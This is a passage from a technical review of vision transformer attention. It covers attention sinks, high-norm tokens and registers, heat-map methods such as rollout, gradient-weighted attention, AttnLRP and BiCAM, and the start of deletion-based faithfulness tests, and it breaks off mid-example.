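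Qin and colleagues describe copying as reusing the teacher's frozen projection matrices, whereas Li's group copied the attention weights. But the failures also occurred with distillation, which the two studies define in the same way. Without the added components, the distilled students reproduced the teachers' attention well in early layers but poorly in the last three. Because the standard student couldn't fully reproduce these teachers' attention patterns, the failures don't show that the patterns are useless.

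### Whether the model needs the regions it attends to

Attention transfer shows that the whole attention pattern can help a student network learn. It doesn't show that a model needs the particular regions highlighted on a class-token map, because the student also receives the attention weights of every patch query.

A clear outline also doesn't predict whether a teacher's attention will help. Qin and colleagues scored four Base-size models for locating objects. The best, DINO, and the worst, DeiT, both helped their students, while the two in between, DINOv2 and CLIP, harmed theirs. Adding the missing components made the transfer useful for all the families that had failed, but its effect on the students' maps varied. The localisation score rose from 76.1 to 83.7 with a small DINOv2 teacher but fell from 68.2 to 51.6 with BEiTv2, even though the BEiTv2 student became a better classifier.

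*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) tests more directly whether the highlighted regions contain useful information. It uses DINO's attention maps to choose which parts of an image to examine for classification. This worked better overall than choosing them with UNISAL, a salience model trained on human gaze, so the places people look aren't necessarily the most useful for a classifier. However, DINO's choices covered more of the image, which could explain some of the advantage.

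A region may also contain useful information without DINO's output depending on it. Tokens mix information from layer to layer, so the class token may be able to get information about a dog from the patches around the dog. Deletion tests check for this dependence by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes.

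## Why attention lands on empty background patches

Attention maps from large vision transformers often contain a few very bright squares on empty sky or a bare wall, while the object in the photograph, such as a dog, stays dim. Selection, grouping and context don't explain these spots, because a patch of sky doesn't matter to the label, doesn't resemble the dog patches that attend to it, and tells them little about their surroundings.

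The spots come from high-norm tokens and attention sinks. A high-norm token is a patch token whose vector is far longer than those of other patches. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most queries, whatever the image shows there. The same patch is often both, but not always.

### Where surplus weight goes

Softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head matches faces with eyes, and the photograph shows an empty beach. No query has a good match, but spreading the weight evenly would add the average of all the patches' values to every token. The head can avoid this if one token has a key that matches nearly every query and a value close to zero. If 90% of a query's weight goes to a value of length 0.05 and 10% to values of length 1, the residual connection adds a vector of length at most 0.145, which leaves the query's token almost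 unchanged.

Su and colleagues call this explanation the no-op theory, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Their survey reproduces measurements from a vision transformer in which attention concentrated on background patches with unusually small value vectors, as the theory predicts.

The survey also gives a formal test for a sink, which compares the total weight a token receives from all queries with the average total across tokens. One threshold it mentions is 1,000 times the average, which can only work for long sequences. Each query's weights sum to 1, so the average total is 1, and with the 197 queries in ViT-B/16, a token's total can be at most 197.

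### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

The no-op theory explains why a sink is useful, but not why it forms on a patch of sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of the spots. It reports the lengths of the output tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers and about 1.1 billion parameters. Most patch tokens had lengths below 100, but a separate group was much longer. The paper uses a cutoff of 150, chosen by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

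These tokens began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 model sizes. They usually lay on patches that were very similar to their four neighbours before the first layer, such as patches of uniform background.

To find out what the long tokens contain, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
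|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | Not applicable | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens were also worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. Yet a single high-norm token was usually enough to identify an aircraft. Since these tokens tended to lie on empty background, the information must have come from other patches. Their advantage over ordinary tokens in classification was only about 3 points on ImageNet.

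Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model discards the content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probes are evidence that the tokens contain this information, but not that later layers use it.

If the model needs storage, extra tokens could provide it without using up patches. The researchers trained DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) with extra tokens called registers, which the model discards at the output. High-norm tokens then appeared among the registers instead of the patches. One register was enough to clean up DINOv2's attention maps. The standard four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

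Registers made little difference to classification, raising DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. They mattered more for LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. With DINOv2 features, its success rate on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, and the value matrix had already filtered out the high-norm tokens. This is again consistent with those tokens being attention sinks with small value vectors.

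### The neurons that create the long vectors

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long vectors to individual neurons, the intermediate entries of the feed-forward module. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the length of the longest patch token jumped after the feed-forward module of layer 6, and the class token's attention to a single patch rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the patch with the long vector. In DINOv2-Large, the jump came at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

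A few neurons first add a huge vector to some redundant patch tokens, and attention then concentrates on those tokens. The neurons write mainly to the same few vector entries, which gives the tokens a shared direction that the key matrix can turn into a match for most queries. Vector length alone probably doesn't attract attention, because layer normalisation rescales every token before the model computes queries and keys.

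To test whether the neurons cause the sinks, Jiang and colleagues took each neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. Both the long vector and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. The researchers could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Giving random neurons the same high activations had little effect. This is strong evidence that the neurons determine where a sink forms, and shows that a patch needn't be empty to become one.

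The same procedure can move the activity to an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros, called a "test-time register", without retraining the model. This raised LOST's success rate with DINOv2-Large from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Silencing the neurons without moving their activity lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having a sink somewhere, though it doesn't have to be an image patch.

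Removing existing sinks can also cause new ones to form. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found about two or three sinks per image in CLIP ViT-L/14. When they masked the strongest sink in the middle layers, another patch's vector grew long and that patch became a sink, and masking it caused the same thing to happen again. Lu and colleagues attribute the original selection of sinks to competition in layers 9 and 10, where candidate tokens dampen one another and the feed-forward modules amplify small differences in vector length. By layers 11 and 12, the selected tokens absorb much of the attention.

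Sinks can be essential in the middle layers, but in the last layers they seem to do more harm than good by taking attention weight from useful patches. When Lu and colleagues replaced the sinks in the last layers with nearby ordinary tokens, CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 37.5% of COCO captions, up from 35.3%.

### Stored information or a constant

Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens pass on to other tokens. Darcet and colleagues describe high-norm tokens as storage for information about the image. Su and colleagues describe another view, in which these tokens act as a bias, adding nearly the same vector to other tokens regardless of the image.

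*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the register with the largest norm looks almost constant across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, because a few enormous entries dominate the calculation. For example, the vectors (1000, 1, 0) and (1000, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of almost 1, but it drops to 0.5 if the first entry of each is reduced to 1. Layer normalisation shrinks the enormous entries before the model computes keys and values, so the remaining entries can still carry information that differs between images.

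In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that this information concerns colour tone, lighting and coarse layout. Their evidence is indirect. They measured how smoothly the numbers vary along a register's feature vector and found that this smoothness correlated only moderately with the smoothness of the image.

The two views are compatible, since a token can supply a near-constant vector to one head and information about the image to another. Jiang and colleagues found signs of both in DINOv2-Large. A linear probe on the test-time register reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a central patch. But they also merged four trained registers into a single token by keeping only the most extreme value of each entry. The merged token's effect on the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the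 original registers, so holding a few large values seems to account for much, but not all, of what registers do.

### Which findings hold in other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) tested five claims from the original study on more models. It covered DINO, DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP, as well as Swin and PVT, a pyramid-shaped transformer that reduces the number of tokens in stages.

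| Original claim | Where it held | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-Giant | DINOv2-Large had bright spots without matching high-norm tokens |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | The largest DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP models | Smaller models had them too, including OpenCLIP-Base |
| High-norm tokens lie on redundant patches | DINOv2-Giant, OpenCLIP-Base, DeiT III-Medium | Weak in Swin, absent in PVT |
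| They hold less local and more global information | DINOv2-Giant; mostly OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT III-Medium | Swin and PVT each reversed part of the pattern |
| Registers clean the maps without lowering accuracy | DINOv2 | The other families had no available models with registers |

The exception to the first claim may depend on where one measures the tokens' norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them at the output of the last layer, but the attention map comes from the tokens that enter that layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the norms of the highest-norm patch tokens in DINOv2-Large shrink in the last layer. A token could therefore have a high norm when it draws attention and an ordinary one at the output. The distinction between high attention and high norm is still useful, because a reader who checks only one can miss the other.

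The second result refines the original claim more than it contradicts it. Darcet and colleagues had found the size limit only within DINOv2, and they had already reported bright spots in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT III models. Size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens appear, since OpenCLIP-Base had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge, while DINOv2-Base had none.

The evidence that high-norm tokens hold global information is fairly consistent among plain vision transformers. Probes on these tokens classified ImageNet images more accurately than probes on ordinary tokens in DINOv2-Giant (68.3% against 50.0%), OpenCLIP-Base (69.5% against 59.2%) and DeiT III-Medium (79.0% against 69.2%). The evidence that high-norm tokens lose information about their position is weaker. In OpenCLIP-Base, probes predicted the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens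 than from ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although their average error was larger.

The oddest result was for PVT, whose high-norm tokens could be used to predict their own positions perfectly. The study counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens, so this is about one per image. If that token is usually in the same place, its position is easy to predict, and the result is weak evidence about what the token stores.

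### Moving the sinks out of the image

Su and colleagues point out in their survey that registers move attention sinks but don't eliminate them. The sink is now a register instead of a background patch.

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe a model that controls a simulated robot using three cameras. To find out why the robot failed at some tasks, they plotted the attention from the tokens that represent its next actions to the image patches. The same few patches received high attention in every camera, frame and episode, and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97.

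The pretrained image encoder's position embeddings (learned position vectors) caused attention to land on empty background patches. One cell's position embedding had a length of 313, while the average was 22. The 12 most attended cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images, although they made up less than 5% of the grid. These cells were in the same place in every image, unlike the attention sinks that Darcet and colleagues studied, which depended on whether a patch was redundant.

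The team added eight registers per camera, along with more empty tokens and artificial sinks, which are extra keys and values that belong to no token, in other parts of the model. But early in training the new registers had barely changed, and the old cells still drew the attention. The team then manually copied the position embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers and replaced each original embedding with the average of its neighbours. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps, and the attention maps began to follow objects and the robot's grippers.

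Larchenko and colleagues made several changes together and didn't test them separately, so it's unclear which one made the maps readable. The published maps from before and after the changes also come from different tasks and use different colour scales. The team reports no evidence that the changes made the robot more successful, so their main benefit was easier debugging.

### Interpreting bright spots and clean maps

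A wall patch that is bright in an attention map may be a place where the model stores information or puts surplus attention weight. In either case, the attention isn't evidence that the wall itself influenced the prediction. Lepori and colleagues suspected that attention sinks also account for some of the weight that object patches give to the background in later layers.

Averaging the maps of many unrelated images can reveal sinks with a fixed position, like those in the robot's cameras. Sinks that move with the content are easier to find by plotting the length of each token, preferably as it enters the layer the map comes from. Hong and colleagues also use a measure that accounts for the values:

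write mass of token t = (total weight t receives) × (length of its value)²

Suppose a sky patch receives a total attention weight of 40 and has a value vector of length 0.1, while a dog patch receives a total weight of 2 and has a value vector of length 1. The sky patch's write mass is 0.4 and the dog patch's is 2, but a map of the attention weights would show the sky patch as 20 times as bright.

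A clean map can also mislead, because it usually leaves out the registers. If the colours are scaled from the map's own lowest value to its highest, the map looks the same whether the patches receive 90% of the class token's attention weight or 10%. Lappe and Giese measured this share in the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. In the Small and Base models, most of the weight went to patches. In the Large and Giant models, more went to the registers, and for some images the Giant model's class token gave almost no weight to the patches.

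Lappe and Giese let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers in the last layer, and compared the results with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the relations between images almost perfectly. In the larger models they no longer did, and in the Giant model the registers came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one image, the Giant model's attention map is clean, but the information gathered from the patches has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total attention output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this extreme for every image.

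The registers' information about the image must have come from patches in earlier layers. The prediction therefore still depends on regions of the photograph, but the last layer's map no longer shows which ones. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a 3D vision model that deliberately relies on this kind of storage. The model uses registers to exchange information between images and keeps the registers for later tasks.

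Removing the registers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Lappe and Giese found a similar mismatch in large models without registers, because the residual connection lets the class token carry forward information it gathered in earlier layers. A map of the last layer's attention weights doesn't show that information, even if the map looks clean.

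## How heat maps are built from attention

A map of the last layer's attention weights leaves out what the class token gathered in earlier layers and doesn't show how any of the information it gathers affects the prediction. Researchers have built fuller heat maps by also taking into account the earlier layers, the value vectors, the class to be explained and, most recently, the evidence against that class.

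### Last-layer weights

The simplest heat map takes the class token's row from the last layer's attention matrix and averages it over the heads, as Baxevanakis and colleagues do. If A_h is the attention matrix of head h and there are H heads, patch j gets the value

map(j) = (1/H) Σ_h A_h(class token, j)

Plotting software then enlarges the grid of patch values to the size of the photograph. The smooth blobs on a published heat map usually come from this enlargement, because the model gives each 16-by-16-pixel square only one value.

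This map shows which positions supplied the class token with values in the last layer. Treating it as an explanation requires assuming that each token still represents its own patch and that a patch's weight measures its contribution. Swin and PVT have no class token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues average over all queries as well as all heads. Their maps for these models therefore show how much attention each position receives from the whole image.

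### Attention rollout

Rollout drops the assumption that a late token still represents its own patch. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the class token's weights were almost uniform above the third layer, apparently because the tokens had mixed so much that they all carried similar information.

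Rollout traces the weights back to the input. Let W be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. If the values were simply the tokens z, the attention module and its residual connection would together compute z + Wz, or (W + I)z, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A_1

Here L is the number of layers. The heat map comes from the class token's row of the product. For each input patch, rollout multiplies the weights along every path from the class token back to that patch, then adds up the results.

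Suppose a model has two layers, a class token and two patches, a and b. In layer 1, a attends only to b, while b and the class token attend to themselves. In layer 2, the class token attends only to a. The class token's row then depends on the method:

| Method | Class token | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplying the weights without the identity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
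| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In layer 2, rollout leaves 0.5 on the class token and moves 0.5 to token a. In layer 1, token a keeps half of its share and passes the other half to token b. The last-layer map misses token b because it doesn't account for the mixing of b's content into a in layer 1. Multiplying the weights without the identity does include that mixing, but it misses token a because it leaves out the content that a kept.

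The equal result for a and b depends on the fixed factor of 0.5, which assumes that the residual connection and the attention output matter equally. If each token were ten times as long as the attention output added to it, factors of 10/11 and 1/11 would describe this better and would give about 0.083 for a and about 0.008 for b. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, call rollout empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions.

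Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent residual paths, but it gives them the same importance in every layer and for every token. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) overstates this limitation when it lists residual paths among the things rollout ignores.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the class token to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, attention flow gives 0.5 to the class token and to each patch. These scores total 1.5 because the three maximum flows are computed separately. Attention flow is also far slower than rollout. Its number of steps grows with d²n⁴, compared with dn² for rollout, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, d²n⁴ is about 217 billion and dn² is about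 466,000.

Rollout needs a continuous path from the patches to a class token. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore doesn't apply it to Swin, which has no class token and computes attention within separate windows. For ViT, the paper argues that rollout is close to the model's own computation because it uses the matrices that route information during the prediction. But these matrices determine only the proportions in which values are mixed, not what the values contain.

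### What the weights leave out

Suppose a head gives a patch an attention weight of 1, but the patch's value vector is zero. The head adds nothing to the token, yet the last-layer map shows the patch at full brightness, and rollout moves half of the token's share to that patch.

Attention sinks with small value vectors come close to this case. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that combine images and text, and found that removing visual sinks from models with full attention changed the attention maps but left the answers nearly the same. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) notes that the high-norm tokens of vision transformers don't fit this account of sinks as tokens that contribute little, and an attention weight alone can't distinguish the two kinds of token.

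Contributions from different heads can also cancel. If two heads give all their weight to the same patch, but one adds the vector (1, 0) to the class token and the other adds (−1, 0), the total is zero. The average map still shows that patch at 1.

Rollout also skips the feed-forward modules, going directly from one attention matrix to the next. A feed-forward unit might respond only when a token contains signs of both a trunk and a tusk, but rollout can't show that the prediction depends on the combination.

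Finally, the weights aren't tied to any class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout gives the same map for an image whichever class is being explained. If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" is also the map for "zebra". The same is true of maps made from last-layer weights.

### Weighting attention by the class score

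A class score is the number the classifier assigns to a class before converting its scores to probabilities. An attention weight's gradient measures how fast this score would change if that weight increased slightly while the other weights stayed the same. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives an estimate of how much that weight contributes to the class score.

Suppose a head in the last layer gives a weight of 0.6 to an elephant patch and 0.4 to a zebra patch. The gradients for "elephant" are 2 and −1, and the gradients for "zebra" are −1 and 3:

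| Patch | Attention weight | Weight × gradient for "elephant" | Weight × gradient for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Zebra | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

The gradient takes the value vector into account. If y is the class score, o_i is the head's output for token i, and v_j is the value of patch j, then

gradient of y with respect to A(i, j) = v_j · (gradient of y with respect to o_i)

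A patch with a zero value vector therefore has a gradient of zero, and it disappears from the map however much attention it receives.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine this weighting with the idea behind rollout. For each layer, they multiply every weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

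Ā = average over heads of (gradient × A)⁺

Starting with R = I, they then update R from the first layer to the last:

R ← R + ĀR

The class token's row of the final R is the heat map. It estimates which patches supported the chosen class, directly or through other patches. The update is the same as multiplying R by (I + Ā), so the method works like rollout but uses (I + Ā) as the matrix for each layer.

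This change affects how much indirect paths count. In the two-layer example, gradient weighting might reduce both the class token's weight on a and a's weight on b from 1 to 0.1. The map would then give 0.1 to a and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to b, whereas rollout gave them equal shares. Chefer and colleagues observe that gradient weighting typically makes the values smaller, so this version favours patches the class token attended to directly.

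Chefer and colleagues use gradients partly because heads differ in importance, so a plain average over heads distorts the map. But they set negative products to zero before averaging, so opposite contributions can't cancel. If one head adds 1 to the class score through a patch and another subtracts 1, the average is 0.5, although the net effect is zero. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to the attention weights, so removing a patch completely could have a different effect.

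The 2021 version also works for models that combine text and images, and for object detectors. A detector has a separate query for each object it finds, so the method can produce a map for each detection.

A simpler class-specific method adapts Grad-CAM, a technique for convolutional networks that weights internal feature maps by the gradient of a class score. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the class token's attention in the last layer. They couldn't use the patch tokens from ViT's final output because the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradients for the patch tokens are zero. Their method ties the map to a class, but it again leaves out the earlier layers.

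### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one class and divides it among the inputs to the last layer, then among the inputs to the layer before, and so on. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle as conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and an output of 3, to which one input contributed 2 and another 1. The inputs then receive relevances of 4 and 2.

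Residual connections complicate this division because they can add large numbers of opposite sign. If a token's old content is 100 and the attention output is −99, their sum is 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 100 and −99, which still add up to 1 but can be far larger than the other values on the map. In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts by their absolute size, so they become 100/199 and 99/199. This keeps the numbers small but makes the negative share positive.

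The method doesn't use the relevance that reaches the pixels. It takes the relevance that reaches each attention matrix, written here as R_h for head h, and combines it with the gradient:

Ā = I + average over heads of (gradient × R_h)⁺

It then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. The 2021 version is simpler because it replaces R_h with the attention weights themselves.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives something closer to the relevance squared, so the resulting values no longer sum to the class score. They also left the 2020 relevance method out of their comparisons because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests.

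Their own method, AttnLRP, doesn't use rollout. It passes relevance back through every operation until it reaches the input. When an attention module multiplies weights by values, AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products, then splits each product's share equally between the weight and the value. For output entry p of token j, the relevance of the weight on patch i is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R_jp / (2O_jp)

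O is the attention output, V contains the values, and R_jp is the relevance of output entry O_jp. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5, and their values are 3 and −1. The output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If this output has a relevance of 1, the first product receives 1.5 and the second receives −0.5. Each product's relevance is split equally between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value get 0.75 each, and the second weight and value get −0.25 each. These four shares add up to 1. A patch with a value of zero would receive no relevance.

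AttnLRP passes the relevance assigned to a value back to the patch that supplied it, and the relevance assigned to an attention weight back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A patch can therefore receive relevance both for the information it passed on and for its effect on the attention weights. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues stops relevance at the softmax, so it leaves out the effect on the weights.

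Each of the other operations needs its own rule. AttnLRP passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged, because a standard linear approximation would assign over 99% of the relevance to a constant instead of the tokens. It also covers the feed-forward modules, which some early relevance methods for transformers skipped. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, because the standard rule for linear layers produces noisy maps.

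The whole calculation can be very compact. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as

relevance = input × modified gradient

where software changes the usual gradient rules at the softmax, the normalisation and the other nonlinear steps. AttnLRP therefore assumes that its rules divide credit sensibly. Conservation doesn't guarantee this, because many different divisions have the same total. The equal split between weights and values, for example, follows from treating them as two factors of one product, and not from evidence that they mattered equally for a particular image.

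### How a sink spoils rollout

Rollout works poorly when many queries attend to the same token, called a sink, because weight accumulates on that token from layer to layer. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) measures a sink's strength as the average weight it receives from a chosen set of queries, without assuming what the sink does. Suppose every other token gives the sink a weight of 0.5 in each of the last six layers, and the sink attends only to itself. Rollout moves a quarter of the remaining weight to the sink in each layer, so after six layers 0.75⁶, or about 18%, is left for all the other tokens.

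The sink ends up with 82% although it never received more than half of any other token's attention. *ASAP* (2026), which uses rollout to decide which tokens a model can discard, describes this as a Markov chain, a process that moves from token to token with fixed probabilities. The sink accumulates weight because the process moves there easily and rarely leaves. In the layers before the sink forms, rollout passes part of this weight to the patches that the sink's token attended to. If the sink's values are close to zero, almost all of this weight is misleading.

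Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, use statistical filtering to remove noise from rollout. Their method, RFEM, performs a separate rollout for each head number, so the first head in layer 1 leads to the first head in layer 2, and so on. For each of the resulting matrices, it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ and keeps only unusually high values:

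filtered value = 1 if the rollout value is at least μ + Kσ, otherwise 0

K sets how strict the filter is. RFEM then adds up the filtered maps, weighting each by the highest value in its rollout matrix. The result shows which patches received unusually high weight, and the method assumes that these patches are important.

The filter removes the low background values that rollout often produces, but it doesn't remove a sink. Suppose a row of ten patches has one sink at 0.55, a dog patch at 0.13 and eight other patches at 0.04 each. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. With K = 1, the threshold is about 0.25, so only the sink remains. Without the sink, the threshold for the other nine patches would be about 0.08, and the dog patch would pass. The final step can make this worse, because a head with a strong sink has a high maximum and gets more weight.

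*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts rollout to models that process video and text. To reduce the influence of noisy heads, it weights each head by its highest attention to the visual tokens. This carries a similar risk, because a head that gives most of its attention to one empty patch would also get a high weight. Achtibat and colleagues mention an earlier filter by Gildenblat that instead discards excessively strong values. That could remove sinks, but it could also remove a small object whose high weight is justified.

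Keeping heads separate also has a drawback. Head numbers are arbitrary, and each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before the next layer uses them. Renumbering the heads in a layer and rearranging the corresponding weights would change the RFEM map but not the model's predictions. Abnar and Zuidema had already noted that an analysis of individual heads has to account for this mixing.

Ayyar and colleagues also offer a class-specific version, which multiplies every attention weight by its gradient before the rollout. This reduces the influence of sinks more directly, since a near-zero value vector also makes the gradient small. However, their formula keeps negative products, so a path with values of −0.2 and −0.3 contributes +0.06, as if it supported the class.

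A simpler check is to report how much attention goes to each group of tokens. After Larchenko and colleagues moved the sinks out of the image patches in their robot model, they found this breakdown useful for diagnosing problems.

### Evidence for and against a class

Setting negative values to zero hides the difference between a patch that has no effect and one that lowers the class score. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the sign. Their method, BiCAM, computes a map for each layer from the class token's attention, the value vectors and the gradient of the class score:

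map for one layer = Σ_h (V_h · g_h) × softmax(scores_h / T)

Here g_h is the gradient of the class score with respect to head h's output for the class token. BiCAM adds up the maps of the last two thirds of the layers (the last eight in ViT-B/16). On the elephant and zebra photograph, a map for "elephant" would show the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and a map for "zebra" would reverse the colours.

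The product V_h · g_h is the same gradient of an attention weight that Chefer and colleagues use. Apart from the factor T, one layer of BiCAM therefore has the same values as the class token's row in their 2021 method before they remove the negative ones. BiCAM keeps the negative values and adds the layers instead of multiplying them.

Adding the layers avoids the blurring that repeated multiplication can cause, and a sink can't accumulate weight from layer to layer. But BiCAM doesn't trace information that reached the class token through another patch. In the two-layer example, it would give b nothing even if all of a's useful content came from b. Like the last-layer map, it assumes that each token still represents its own patch.

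T is a temperature that flattens the attention weights. With Su and Luo's choice of T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. BiCAM thus uses weights that the model never used. Su and Luo found that the original weights produced overly concentrated maps. They chose the temperature and the number of layers by testing on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, where these settings located objects best. A map tuned this way may outline objects better without explaining the model's decision more accurately.

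Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change. If the zebra is blue, slightly strengthening its contribution would lower the "elephant" score, but removing the zebra from the photograph wouldn't necessarily raise it. Like BiCAM, AttnLRP can show opposing evidence, because its relevance values can be negative.

### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

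A class-specific map is computed for one output, such as "elephant". A class-blind map traces the flow of information to the class token, regardless of how the classifier uses it. When a test measures the effect on one class, comparing the two directly favours the class-specific map because it uses information about that class that the class-blind map does not.

To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues turn class-specific methods into class-blind ones by using the absolute values of the gradients and averaging the resulting maps over all classes. In the example with two animals, the elephant patch gets (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9 and the zebra patch gets (0.4 + 1.2)/2 = 0.8. The averaged map shows that both patches matter but no longer shows which class each one supports.

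A heat map may not depend on the class even if its formula includes the class. Chefer and colleagues found that standard relevance propagation produced nearly the same map for different classes. A simple way to check is to compare the maps for two objects in the same photograph.

### What the maps cost

The methods differ in what they include and in how much computation they need after the model has made its prediction:

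| Method | Specific to one class | Includes value vectors | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | No | No | Almost none |
| Rollout | No | No | Multiplying the attention matrices |
| RFEM | Only the class version | Only the class version | A rollout for each head, and a backward pass for the class version |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | Yes | Through the gradient | One backward pass |
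| Relevance with gradients (2020) | Yes | Through the gradient and relevance | A backward pass and relevance propagation |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | One modified backward pass |
| BiCAM | Yes | Yes | One backward pass |

A backward pass computes gradients from the output back to the input, so it requires access to the model's internal values and enough memory to store them. AttnLRP can save memory by recomputing some of these values, but this requires a second forward pass. In Su and Luo's tests, BiCAM ran 8.4 times faster than the 2020 relevance method, which also uses a lot of memory because it stores relevance at every layer. According to the documentation for LXT, AttnLRP's software library, relevance propagation is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

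Methods that don't use attention can require much more computation. SHAP estimates each region's contribution by running the model on altered versions of the image, which typically takes hundreds of runs per image, according to *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025). ViT-Shapley trains a separate network to predict these contributions. Su and Luo put the training time at 19 hours for one dataset.

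Yoshikawa and colleagues instead train a vision transformer to produce its own heat map along with the prediction. The classifier that turns the class token into class scores also turns each patch token into a contribution to every class, so the model needs no backward pass to produce the map. During training, the model learns to match example maps, which can come from people or from methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. The trained model is fast, but its maps may repeat errors from those examples.

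## How heat maps are tested against the model's behaviour

Researchers judge heat maps by their faithfulness, which is how well they mark the regions that the model's output depends on, and their plausibility, which is how well they agree with what people consider relevant. If a model recognises a fish by the hands holding it, a faithful map marks the hands. A viewer may mistake this for a fault in the map and find an outline of the fish more plausible, although the outline would describe the model less accurately.

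### The deletion test

A deletion test removes patches in the order the heat map gives and records how well the model still recognises the image. If the map is faithful, removing the most important patches first should ruin the prediction quickly, and removing the least important first should leave it intact for a long time. Suppose an image has only four patches and the model starts out 90% confident:

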